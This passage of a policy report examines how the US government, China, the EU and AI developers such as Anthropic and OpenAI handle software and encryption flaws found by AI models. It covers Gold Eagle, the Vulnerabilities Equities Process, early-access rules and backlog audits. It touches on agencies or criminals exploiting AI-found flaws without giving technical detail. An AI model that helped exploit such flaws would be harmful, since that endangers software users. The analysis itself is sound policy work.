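The central database looks better than the scattered mailboxes on this measure, but its average of 100 comes from many years with no loss and an occasional year in which all 5,000 flaws are lost at once. Makers and administrators can deal with only so many emergencies at a time. If losing twice as many flaws in a year does four times the harm, the central database is safer only if intruders get in less than about once in 400 years. Few institutions could promise that, and it would be especially hard for one that every hostile intelligence service knows about.

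The third row is the closest to Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most finders to keep reporting to the software's maker first. Small projects' poorly secured mailboxes would then still hold the reports, and the government's database would hold another copy. The projects' weak security therefore supports the case for Gold Eagle only if it keeps reports out of those mailboxes or gets the flaws fixed sooner.

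Faster patching could offset the risk of keeping an extra copy in the clearinghouse. If the clearinghouse halved the time that flaws stay unpatched, half as many would be awaiting a patch at any moment, and thieves would get fewer than before even with the extra copy. Moussouris doubts that the team at Carnegie Mellon has enough analysts for a programme of this size, and without more money reports could wait weeks or months for review. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know the time from report to patch with and without the clearinghouse, and how often intruders get into each kind of system. Moussouris has urged the government to record a baseline now.

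Anthropic's unreported findings are a harder case, because the software's makers do not have them. Sending thousands of reports to small projects would put them on less secure systems, where many would sit unread. Anthropic avoids this by keeping the findings to itself, but if someone steals them, the makers will not have begun any fixes.

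## How governments get access to restricted models and their findings

A government can often learn what an AI developer knows about software flaws without stealing the information. It can run the developer's model itself, test a new model before release, receive reports of flaws that others have found, or ask the developer to stop some research or keep the results private. The table shows what the US government learns in each case and which rules might keep it from using that knowledge in attacks.

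| What the government does | What it learns | Limits on using it for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Flaws in whatever software it chooses to search | The VEP review, and any terms the developer sets |
| Tests the model before release | What the model can do, and any flaws that turn up in the tests | The VEP review, and any terms the developer sets |
| Receives reports of flaws | Flaws that companies and researchers want fixed | A 2015 law on information that companies share with the government |
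| Asks a developer to stop or withhold research | Which research looks dangerous, and any results the developer hands over | None that the government has made public |

The VEP limits attacks only loosely, because its board can let an agency keep a flaw and use it.

### The NSA, CISA and Mythos

Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US agencies with access to Claude Mythos Preview included the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, but not CISA. CISA does the most of any agency to defend civilian networks. It warns civilian departments, hospitals and power companies about flaws and helps them respond.

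This doesn't prove that the government prioritized attack over defense. The NSA also protects military and classified networks, and the White House was still negotiating with Anthropic over wider access. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, obtained exceptions.

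CISA's position improved over the summer. In June, President Trump ordered it to help other agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get strong models "where appropriate". He also gave it a role in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Mythos. CISA can therefore benefit from what Mythos finds, but it is unclear whether CISA's analysts can run the model themselves.

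In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which models the agency already had. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The VEP covers only part of that work. If Mythos finds a new flaw in a brand of router, the NSA should submit it for review, just as if an analyst had found it by hand. But the VEP does not cover weaknesses that exist because someone chose a poor setting or never installed an old patch, so the NSA can use a model to find them in foreign networks and break in without asking the other departments. Kosiba said that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law and its own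 rules, but those rules mostly concern whom the agency may spy on.

Where the model runs also matters. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a service the developer controls or installing a copy in a government system. A developer that runs the service can keep records of what the agency searched and what the model found. If the agency has its own copy on classified machines, the developer may never learn of the flaws the model finds, and so can't report them.

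A developer can also set terms, as Anthropic did, but these are a weak check on a government that has other suppliers. In a June directive, the White House encouraged defence and intelligence agencies to buy from several companies to avoid depending on one. Cyber Command is building systems that let its staff switch between models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that staff might even want an open-source Chinese model. Novotny said that existing military rules protect hospitals and schools, and that the command would never let a hacking tool run without human oversight. These rules govern how the military attacks, but do not require it to tell a software maker about a flaw.

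The government can also disrupt its own access. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when the administration restricted Anthropic's new models in a dispute over export controls.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure with four parts:

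1. The NSA and other agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass it, after consulting other officials. Each one becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

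An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. White House adviser David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The government's 30 days of access come before the trusted partners get the model, and those partners may include the companies whose software it can break. The government could therefore search these companies' products with a tool the companies don't yet have. If the NSA submitted a flaw to the VEP on the first day and no other agency objected, the software's maker should hear of it in under three weeks. If an agency objected, the process could take nearly two months, and by then the maker might have had the model for weeks and found the flaw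 itself. Early access is most useful to an agency that wants to use a flaw quickly, before the maker starts looking.

Because the government and the developer choose partners together, the government has some influence over whose software gets fixed first. An agency that relied on flaws in one company's products would have a reason to leave that company off the list. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and a developer can refuse to take part. The government may also know better than a developer which water company or payment system most needs help, which is a good reason to consult it.

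The order also leaves the terms of access to later negotiation, in which developers can ask for limits on how the government uses a model and for promises of nondisclosure. A limit on use could rule out offensive work, though the order doesn't require one. A promise of nondisclosure could instead make offensive work easier, because the VEP exempts flaws that come with a promise of secrecy. A loosely drafted agreement to keep a model's abilities secret might therefore also exempt flaws the agency finds with it. The order's only section on attackers directs the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI for illegal hacking.

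Critics objected most to the classified test. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot decline the label or see and contest the test behind it. Outsiders may also learn less about what the models can do. A letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) cites reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers build on its results. If the tests stay secret, the public will also know less about how many flaws an agency could find with a new model.

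The order expressly creates no licence or permit for AI models, but the government may have more control in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. According to the article, the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei likened to a secret regulatory regime. The article does not name the models or explain what legal power the administration used. In June the administration had used export controls against Anthropic, so it does not need the order to stop a release. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request.

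### Gold Eagle

The same order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. It opened on 14 July, 12 days late. Its job is to collect reports of flaws, check them, remove duplicates and help get the worst ones fixed. It also coordinates searches, so that several teams do not spend money scanning the same program. Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

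Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to its CERT Coordination Center, a team that has long connected bug finders with software makers. Gold Eagle was taking in and checking flaws in July, but its managers were still building a way to send them out without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

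SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A month later, the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were divided over whether the clearinghouse was needed:

- Alex Stamos, the security executive who had also reviewed Cathedral's report, thought private companies were already doing the job well. Congress had given the public warning role to CISA, and Stamos wanted the administration to rebuild that agency after cutting its staff and partnerships.
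- Katie Moussouris of Luta Security objected to the Treasury's leading role, because it has no experience of coordinating repairs and no working relationships with researchers. The administration had some reason to choose it, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.
- Moussouris also doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. A more realistic aim would be to stop federal agencies duplicating each other's searches.
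- Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought checking reports was less useful than it had been, since organisations had become better at separating true AI findings from false ones. Lorenc did see an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

The last point is probably the best argument for Gold Eagle. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a software maker with 50 unfixed flaws could use that information to decide which to fix first.

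But the same exchange can help an agency that carries out cyberattacks. If the NSA's hackers could see the reports, they would know which flaws software makers were about to fix, and could use those flaws in the weeks before the fixes came out or switch to others.

Trump's order does not mention the VEP, and no public document appears to explain how Gold Eagle's reports relate to it. The VEP charter mainly covers flaws that agencies and their contractors find, and does not clearly cover flaws that companies report to get them fixed. If Gold Eagle sends each report to the software's maker promptly, a VEP review would only cause delay. The gap matters when a report waits for weeks, because the charter might not require the NSA to ask anyone before using the flaw in the meantime.

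The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to banning agencies from using the information companies share for spying. The act protects companies from lawsuits over what they share and lets agencies use it only for listed purposes. These include protecting computer systems, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, but not spying on a foreign ministry. A senior White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle depends on the act, which was due to expire in September 2026.

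The limit has two weaknesses. An agency might argue that breaking into a hostile group's computers protects American ones. The law also applies only to what companies share under it. If the NSA used its own copy of Mythos to find a flaw that was already in Gold Eagle's database, it could treat the flaw as its own discovery, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA had used the report in the database to find it.

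### The weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. This gave the US government a harder question than what to do about a bug in one program. The companies had told it promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected types of encryption, and they are keeping their own methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

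A weakness in an encryption method is harder to repair than an ordinary flaw because thousands of products may use the method, and replacing it everywhere takes years. If the method is named before then, attackers will know where to look, but the companies and agencies that have to replace it need to know what to replace first. Even after a ministry replaces the method, anyone who recorded its encrypted messages in 2020 can read them once they learn to break the method. For an agency that collects foreign communications, such a weakness could be worth more than almost any single software flaw.

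VandeHei traces the episode to the summer, when the developers told the NSA and CAISI that their work on the relevant mathematics was progressing unexpectedly fast. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, and the public heard nothing about it for months.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA's own notice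 called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but the agencies did not explain this.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of the guesses that soon followed about which methods were weak. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that someone might have found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier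 reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the sense cryptographers use, which can fall far short of letting anyone read the messages.

None of this is confirmed, but it shows how hard it is to warn people about a weakness without pointing towards it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues that the silence is also risky, because frightened organisations may replace their encryption in a hurry and cause failures. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. He thinks the public explanation should then come from NIST, the federal agency that sets civilian encryption standards, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. NIST issued one short statement on 3 December, which named no method and did not seem to address the secret findings.

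#### The reported pause

The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from mathematics that might break encryption. According to a later New York Times story, both OpenAI and Anthropic had received an NSA request to suspend this research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes both reports. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

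On 6 December, Reuters added that Google had paused too. Its story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google had practically stopped in November. They also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
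- Developers would limit how far paying customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the companies' joint statement does not mention one. Some kind of request still seems likely, because several news organisations reported it independently and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when". The exact terms, and whether every company complied, are less certain.

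A pause could prevent findings that might leak and give banks and governments time to replace weak methods before anyone learns how to attack them. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources noted that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those estimates, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the US lead. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts also thought such controls would harm national security.

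The first-look proposal would change more than a temporary pause would. Developers now choose whether to tell the government about a finding, and they can tell the software's maintainers at the same time. Under the proposed rule, the NSA would learn of every significant weakness before the maintainers did. A clearance rule could also keep a finding from the person who made it. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then bar them from it.

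The NSA's public actions in December were mostly defensive. It warned people and told them which newer methods to adopt. The VEP's board can similarly recommend a defence without describing the flaw. But an agency that warns people can still use the weakness against everyone who is slow to switch. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027.

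Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew about the weaknesses. The companies wrote that these "have always existed", so someone could have found them earlier. Only people with access to classified information can know whether the NSA did. If so, it learned from the developers' reports that its secret was no longer safe, which may be why the public warning followed. Otherwise, the two companies gave the agency knowledge of weaknesses it had not found.

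### Reporting laws in China and the European Union

US developers mostly report flaws to the government by choice. China and the European Union require software makers to report them, though their rules differ greatly.

| | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Gold Eagle) | Nobody | Anything they choose | None | A university database that works with federal agencies |
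| China | Makers | Flaws in their own products | 2 days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| European Union | Makers | Flaws that attackers are already using | 24 hours for a first warning | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

China's rule took effect in September 2021. The maker must describe the flaw and the products that contain it, whether or not a patch exists. The rule also forbids researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. It encourages but does not require researchers to report flaws in other people's products to the ministry, though in practice the pressure to report is stronger. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to its American maintainers. The ministry then suspended its partnership with the company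 for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

The best evidence of intelligence use comes from a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They found that the ministry shares its reports with China's national emergency response team, whose partners include the Beijing branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Other partners had worked with military hackers. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely reason.

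This evidence shows that spies can see the reports and that they had more zero-days after the rule began. It does not link any particular reported flaw to an attack, and China's hackers were improving for other reasons too. Still, the rule gives an intelligence agency early knowledge of flaws without a public review like the VEP. The agency could also learn of flaws that Western models find. If a Glasswing member reported a flaw to a maker covered by the Chinese rule, the maker would have to pass it on within two days, probably long before it had a patch.

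The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. After the first warning, a maker must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other affected countries, but can delay this for security reasons.

In 2023, while the EU was still debating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments would accumulate knowledge of unpatched flaws. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack. The final act gave national teams more room to hold back dangerous details but did not include the ban. Its main protection is that makers have to report only the flaws that attackers are already using. If an AI model found a thousand flaws in commercial products and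 no attacker was using them, the makers would not have to report any to European governments, while in China they would have to report all of them to the ministry within two days.

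## Whether an equities process would fit AI developers

An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software must decide whom to tell and when, much as the NSA does. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator", because it alone set the terms of disclosure and access for Mythos. One response would be to give developers their own version of the VEP, in which people with different interests review each finding together.

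The case for applying an equities process to AI developers is that they are in a similar position to government agencies. Both find software flaws that others cannot. Both decide in private whether to tell the software's maker or keep quiet, and outsiders are harmed if they decide badly.

### How far the analogy holds

A developer's ability to find flaws that others miss may last only months. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argued in June that language models were already as good as almost any security researcher and that anyone, including attackers, could run them. The same month, Google testified to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit for mass attacks. Google added that attackers can do this with less sophisticated models if they build the right software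 around them. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that a researcher has found new flaws using Kimi K3, an open-weight model that British and American government testers rated well below the newest closed models.

These examples show that outsiders can find some of the same flaws, but not that they can find all of them. Valsorda also says that models produce so many possible flaws that the hard part is now working out which are real. The rarest thing a developer has may therefore be its list of confirmed flaws, which in Anthropic's case had passed 6,000 by November.

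Agencies and developers differ most in the choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. An agency can use a secret flaw for spying, but a developer has no spying mission, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies under which they normally report what they find. Developers still have possible motives to report slowly or selectively. A government customer may want a flaw left open, and some of the companies whose software a developer searches are its competitors. Unpublished flaws also make good tests for the next model, because the answers cannot have been in its training data. No public evidence shows that either company has withheld a flaw for such reasons, and a staff shortage is enough to explain Anthropic's backlog.

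Unlike a government agency, an AI developer seldom has a legitimate reason to keep a vulnerability secret. Its review board would therefore mostly decide which software makers to tell first, how many reports a small project can handle, and whether to warn anyone before a patch is available.

Anthropic reports its totals more fully than the government does. It publishes how many flaws it has confirmed, reported and seen patched, while the government's 2023 report gave only the number it had disclosed. But ten departments take part in a VEP decision, including some with a reason to want the flaw fixed, while a developer can decide without any outsider's agreement. OpenAI also reserves the right to deviate from its policy, which "does not create a contract".

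US law does not require a developer to report the flaws it finds in other people's software. According to Just Security, two state laws require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but do not let regulators halt a model's deployment. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy group Disclose.io, describes a Michigan bill that would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that their models assist. A developer could comply with such rules without reporting the flaws it finds.

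The analogy holds best for who is harmed by mistakes. If a report waits in Anthropic's queue and criminals find the same flaw, the people who use the software are harmed. VulnCheck asked how many of the waiting findings adversaries would exploit "before Anthropic ever gets to them". Developers share some of the risk because they run much of the same software, as the US military did when the NSA kept EternalBlue.

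### A process built for dozens of flaws

Jason Healey estimated in 2016, with "moderate confidence", that the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws. He had expected hundreds, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). With only dozens of flaws, officials can debate each one individually.

An equities board could not review every finding from an AI developer. About 800 of Anthropic's findings are confirmed each month, so spending 15 minutes on each would take 200 hours a month, more than a full-time job. Reviewing 1% of them would take two hours, but someone would first have to work out which eight most needed review. The model's own ratings would help little, because Claude rates about nine in ten of its findings critical or high. Software makers face similar numbers. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update.

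The VEP also doesn't address an AI developer's main difficulty, which is getting flaws fixed after reporting them. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, points out that the process covers only whether the software's maker learns of a flaw. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will write or install a fix. Anthropic has already decided to tell the makers, and most of the flaws it has reported have not yet been patched.

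Finally, the VEP binds only government agencies. The White House charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, so it doesn't cover a flaw that a developer never mentions to an official. Three cases show what happens when a developer's findings affect the government's interests.

### An agency finds a flaw with a licensed model

Suppose an NSA analyst runs Mythos on a popular email server and finds a new flaw. The agency should submit the flaw to the VEP, unless its licence for Mythos contains a promise of secrecy that exempts the flaw.

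Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies cover only flaws that each company discovers itself, so neither has promised that the software's maker will hear about flaws a customer finds.

If the model runs on Anthropic's machines, the company may learn of the flaw anyway. Reporting it would protect the server's users but reveal what an intelligence agency was looking at. The charter has no rule for a finding that a supplier can also see, and Anthropic's published policy does not explain what the company would do.

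The board should also expect rediscovery sooner than it would for a flaw that an analyst found by hand, because other customers can run the same model on the same server.

Another difficulty is that agencies have more than one reason to search for flaws. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government. A team that finds a flaw while defending a network can skip the VEP review if it plans to disclose the flaw quickly. If its colleagues then ask to exploit it, the exemption should no longer apply, but outsiders could not tell that the plan had changed.

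A developer could deal with part of this in the licence by requiring government customers to submit every new flaw for review and waiving any secrecy that would trigger the exemption. An agency might refuse and go to another supplier, so these terms would work best if all the leading developers adopted them.

### An agency asks a developer to wait

Suppose Anthropic confirms a serious flaw in remote-access software that companies use. Before Anthropic tells the software's maker, an official asks it to hold the report for 60 days.

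The government now knows about the flaw, so the charter's opening words suggest that the board should consider it. The older policy, as the U.S. government (2015) first released it, was clearer because it expressly covered the handling of flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector". But the charter is about what agencies do with their own knowledge. It has no procedure for asking a private finder to keep quiet, and it does not require an official to get the board's approval before asking.

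Anthropic's policy does not mention government requests either. Anthropic aims to notify software makers "as soon as possible". The exception for a "compelling security-related reason" is in the clause about publishing details, so read strictly, it does not allow Anthropic to delay the first report. But notifying makers quickly is only an aim, and the company also reserves the right to adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances.

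A delay before Anthropic sends its report matters more than a later one, because the 30 days to publication cannot begin until it does. Anthropic's public ledger might show a hash and a date for the finding, but thousands of ordinary findings are also waiting, and an outsider could not tell which ones an agency had asked Anthropic to hold.

OpenAI's policy lets the company, in some circumstances, share a flaw with government bodies that handle vulnerability reports, including CISA, "in addition to, or instead of" the software's maker. This is probably meant to get help when a maker does not respond. Read literally, though, it would allow OpenAI to tell a government and not the maker.

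Some requests to wait are reasonable. Officials who know that foreign spies are already using a flaw may need a few days to warn the victims before a patch alerts the intruders. Anthropic's seven-day target for flaws under attack leaves time for that. A request for 60 days is much harder to justify as protection for users, and it is what an agency would ask for if it wanted to use the flaw itself.

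### A partner finds a flaw in a rival's product

Project Glasswing's members include direct competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. One member could use Mythos to find a flaw that affects another.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has no role here unless the partner is working for the government or passes the flaw to an agency. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover what partners find. The programme's stated purpose was for partners to search their own code and open-source code, so searching a rival's private code would be an unusual use of it.

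A flaw in a shared open-source library is a more realistic case. The partner can protect its own service the same day. Its rival, which uses the same library, has to wait until the maintainers publish a fix or someone warns it.

Quartz (2026) reports that since Anthropic loosened its confidentiality rule in May 2026, partners can share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the press and the public "at their own discretion", provided they follow the norms of responsible disclosure. This lets an honest partner warn a rival, which the earlier rule made difficult, but does not require it to. The reported terms also do not set a deadline for partners to tell the software's maker, or stop a salesperson from hinting that a competitor's service is unsafe.

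Google's Project Zero searches competitors' products and applies the same disclosure deadline to every maker, so a rival can check whether it was treated like the others. Glasswing could adopt a similar rule requiring partners that find a flaw in software they don't own to report it to the maker within a week and not use it in marketing before the maker patches it.

### Public rules for access

Much of the 2026 work that addresses developers directly focuses more on who gets a model than on the flaws the model finds. Garg, Chernow and two colleagues at the US communications company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, propose "Responsible Advanced Access", a set of public rules modelled on coordinated disclosure. The rules would state who is eligible for early access, what participants must do, in what order they get the model, who coordinates them and who sets the terms. They argue that a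 developer that chooses participants alone will overlook parts of the economy it knows little about, and that companies left out will have to guess why.

The security company Rapid7 presented a related plan at a White House consultation in June. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) calls for independent verification before developers widen access, a transparent way of choosing users, and common standards for claims about what models can do.

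Comcast and Rapid7 would both benefit from easier access, but that does not make the argument wrong. Public criteria would help a company that suspected its rivals had got the model through personal connections, and would make it harder for an agency to quietly keep a maker off the list. Garg and colleagues want predefined consequences for misuse, but enforcement would be weak because they expect the scheme to work without heavy regulation or licensing. A developer could ignore the criteria when they became inconvenient. Access rules also do not stop a developer from delaying its report of a flaw it finds itself.

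### Automatic disclosure and expiry dates

Under automatic disclosure, every confirmed flaw goes to the software's maker by a fixed date unless it fits a short list of exceptions. President Obama's review group wanted something close to this for the government in 2013. Anthropic's deadlines are a voluntary version, but they start only when it reports a flaw. A rule that started them at confirmation would also cover the time before the report, and would give a developer a simple answer to an official who asked it to wait.

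The most likely failure is a flood of reports. A developer with a backlog like Anthropic's could meet the deadline by sending thousands of reports in a week, most of which would go unread. According to Risky Bulletin, several bug bounty programmes have already either closed or banned AI-written reports. Rushed patches also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler describe November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA that may have come from rushing to install fixes. A workable rule would therefore let a maintainer ask for a slower pace and expect the developer to send a tested fix with each report. It would need another exception for weaknesses that no single patch can repair, such as those in encryption.

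With an expiry date, the holder may keep a flaw for a while but must disclose it on that date unless a new decision allows it to keep the flaw longer. The VEP now reviews kept flaws each year, but it does not make disclosure the default. Fortune reported in 2016 that civil liberties groups wanted agencies to disclose every flaw after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, both former intelligence employees who had founded security firms, called the groups' reform ideas "mindbogglingly terrible".

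An expiry date on keeping a vulnerability secret might make an intelligence agency lose a working tool in the middle of an operation, and the patch might help a target discover past break-ins. A developer that does not spy faces neither risk, so expiry dates suit developers better than the agencies they were first proposed for.

Expiry dates can fail if an agency renews them routinely. They can also fail if a developer avoids the event that starts the countdown, such as confirmation by a person. In November Anthropic had roughly 28,000 candidate flaws that it had not reported and that no outside firm had reviewed. Most were probably waiting for honest reasons, but a company that wanted to keep a flaw could leave it unconfirmed. A second countdown, starting on the day the model produced a finding it rated critical, would make that harder.

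### A VEP written into law

Members of Congress tried to put the VEP into law with the PATCH Act in 2017. Rapid7, Healey and Daniel now want the government to update the process. In the law review article *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson suggested making more flaws reportable and the process more transparent.

A statute could settle two of the hard cases. It could require an agency to submit any flaw it finds with a commercial model, whatever the licence says about secrecy. It could also forbid officials from asking a company to delay a report unless the board has approved the request and set an end date. A new president could not drop these rules by rewriting a policy. But the board would still meet in secret, and Congress would be writing into law a procedure that already works poorly for large numbers of flaws. Congress should leave details such as deadlines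 and group decisions to regulations that officials can change.

Extending the same process to AI developers would be a mistake. If developers had to bring their findings to the board, the intelligence agencies would see thousands of flaws before the software makers did and would vote on whether to tell the makers at all. This would be close to China's rule, and companies that now report flaws by default would need permission to do so.

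*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, avoids this problem by having Congress require developers to report dangerous abilities in their models instead. The reports would go to an office in the Commerce Department, which would alert the agencies responsible for defence. The proposal budgets $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports. Officials could prepare once they learned that a model could find and exploit flaws, but software makers would not learn about the flaws in their products.

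### Keeping reports away from offensive agencies

Companies will be more willing to report flaws to the government if its hackers cannot read the reports. Gold Eagle does not clearly keep the reports from them. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle is managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon), which includes the NSA. Rapid7 has asked for CISA to be clearly in charge, and in 2023 European security experts asked for a ban on using such reports to carry out attacks.

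Under separation, a civilian agency would receive the reports, check them and pass them to software makers. The NSA could warn the agency about flaws that foreign hackers are using, but the NSA's offensive staff could not search the database. This would remove the temptation to exploit reported flaws and make a breach of the rules easier to define. A drawback is that some of the government's best analysts work at the NSA, and CISA has lost staff.

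The barrier could fail even if nobody breaks into the database. People change jobs and can let a hint slip, and the NSA can also find the same flaw independently. A log of everyone who opens each report would not prevent this, but investigators could compare it with the dates when the NSA submitted flaws to the VEP.

Congress would not have to act first. Wiley suggests that the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle could provide confidentiality if the 2015 information-sharing act lapses. Large developers could insist that those terms also forbid offensive use of their findings. They have some bargaining power because participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary and it depends on what they report.

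### Auditing a developer's backlog

Nobody outside an AI developer can currently check whether it reports everything it should. Anthropic pays six security firms to examine findings, but their job is to decide whether each flaw Anthropic sends them is real.

No proposal from 2026 seems to call for an audit of unreported flaws, although several come close. Rapid7's proposal for independent verification concerns access to models. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, includes a colleague's call for qualified outsiders to test models, because the June order's procedure is entirely internal to the government. Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its testing framework, so outsiders cannot judge that work either.

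An auditor of the backlog would start from the records of what a model found, then trace a sample of confirmed flaws to check when the developer told the software's maker, who heard before the maker did, and whether anyone had asked for a delay. If a developer had 6,000 confirmed flaws and had improperly held back 2% of them, or 120, an auditor who checked 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 120. If the developer had held back only five, the chance would be about 12%.

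Random checks would expose widespread delay but could easily miss a few flaws held back as a favour to an intelligence agency, which would rather have five excellent flaws than 120 ordinary ones. The auditor should therefore also review every finding in the most dangerous category and the developer's correspondence with governments. The audit should cover internal models too, because companies use their most capable models themselves well before release and may never release some of them. O'Brien makes this point about the NSA's tests.

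An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to complain. The auditor also becomes one more person who knows about unpatched flaws. The risk of a leak would be lower if the auditor worked on the developer's premises and took no copies out of the building.

### Publishing the numbers

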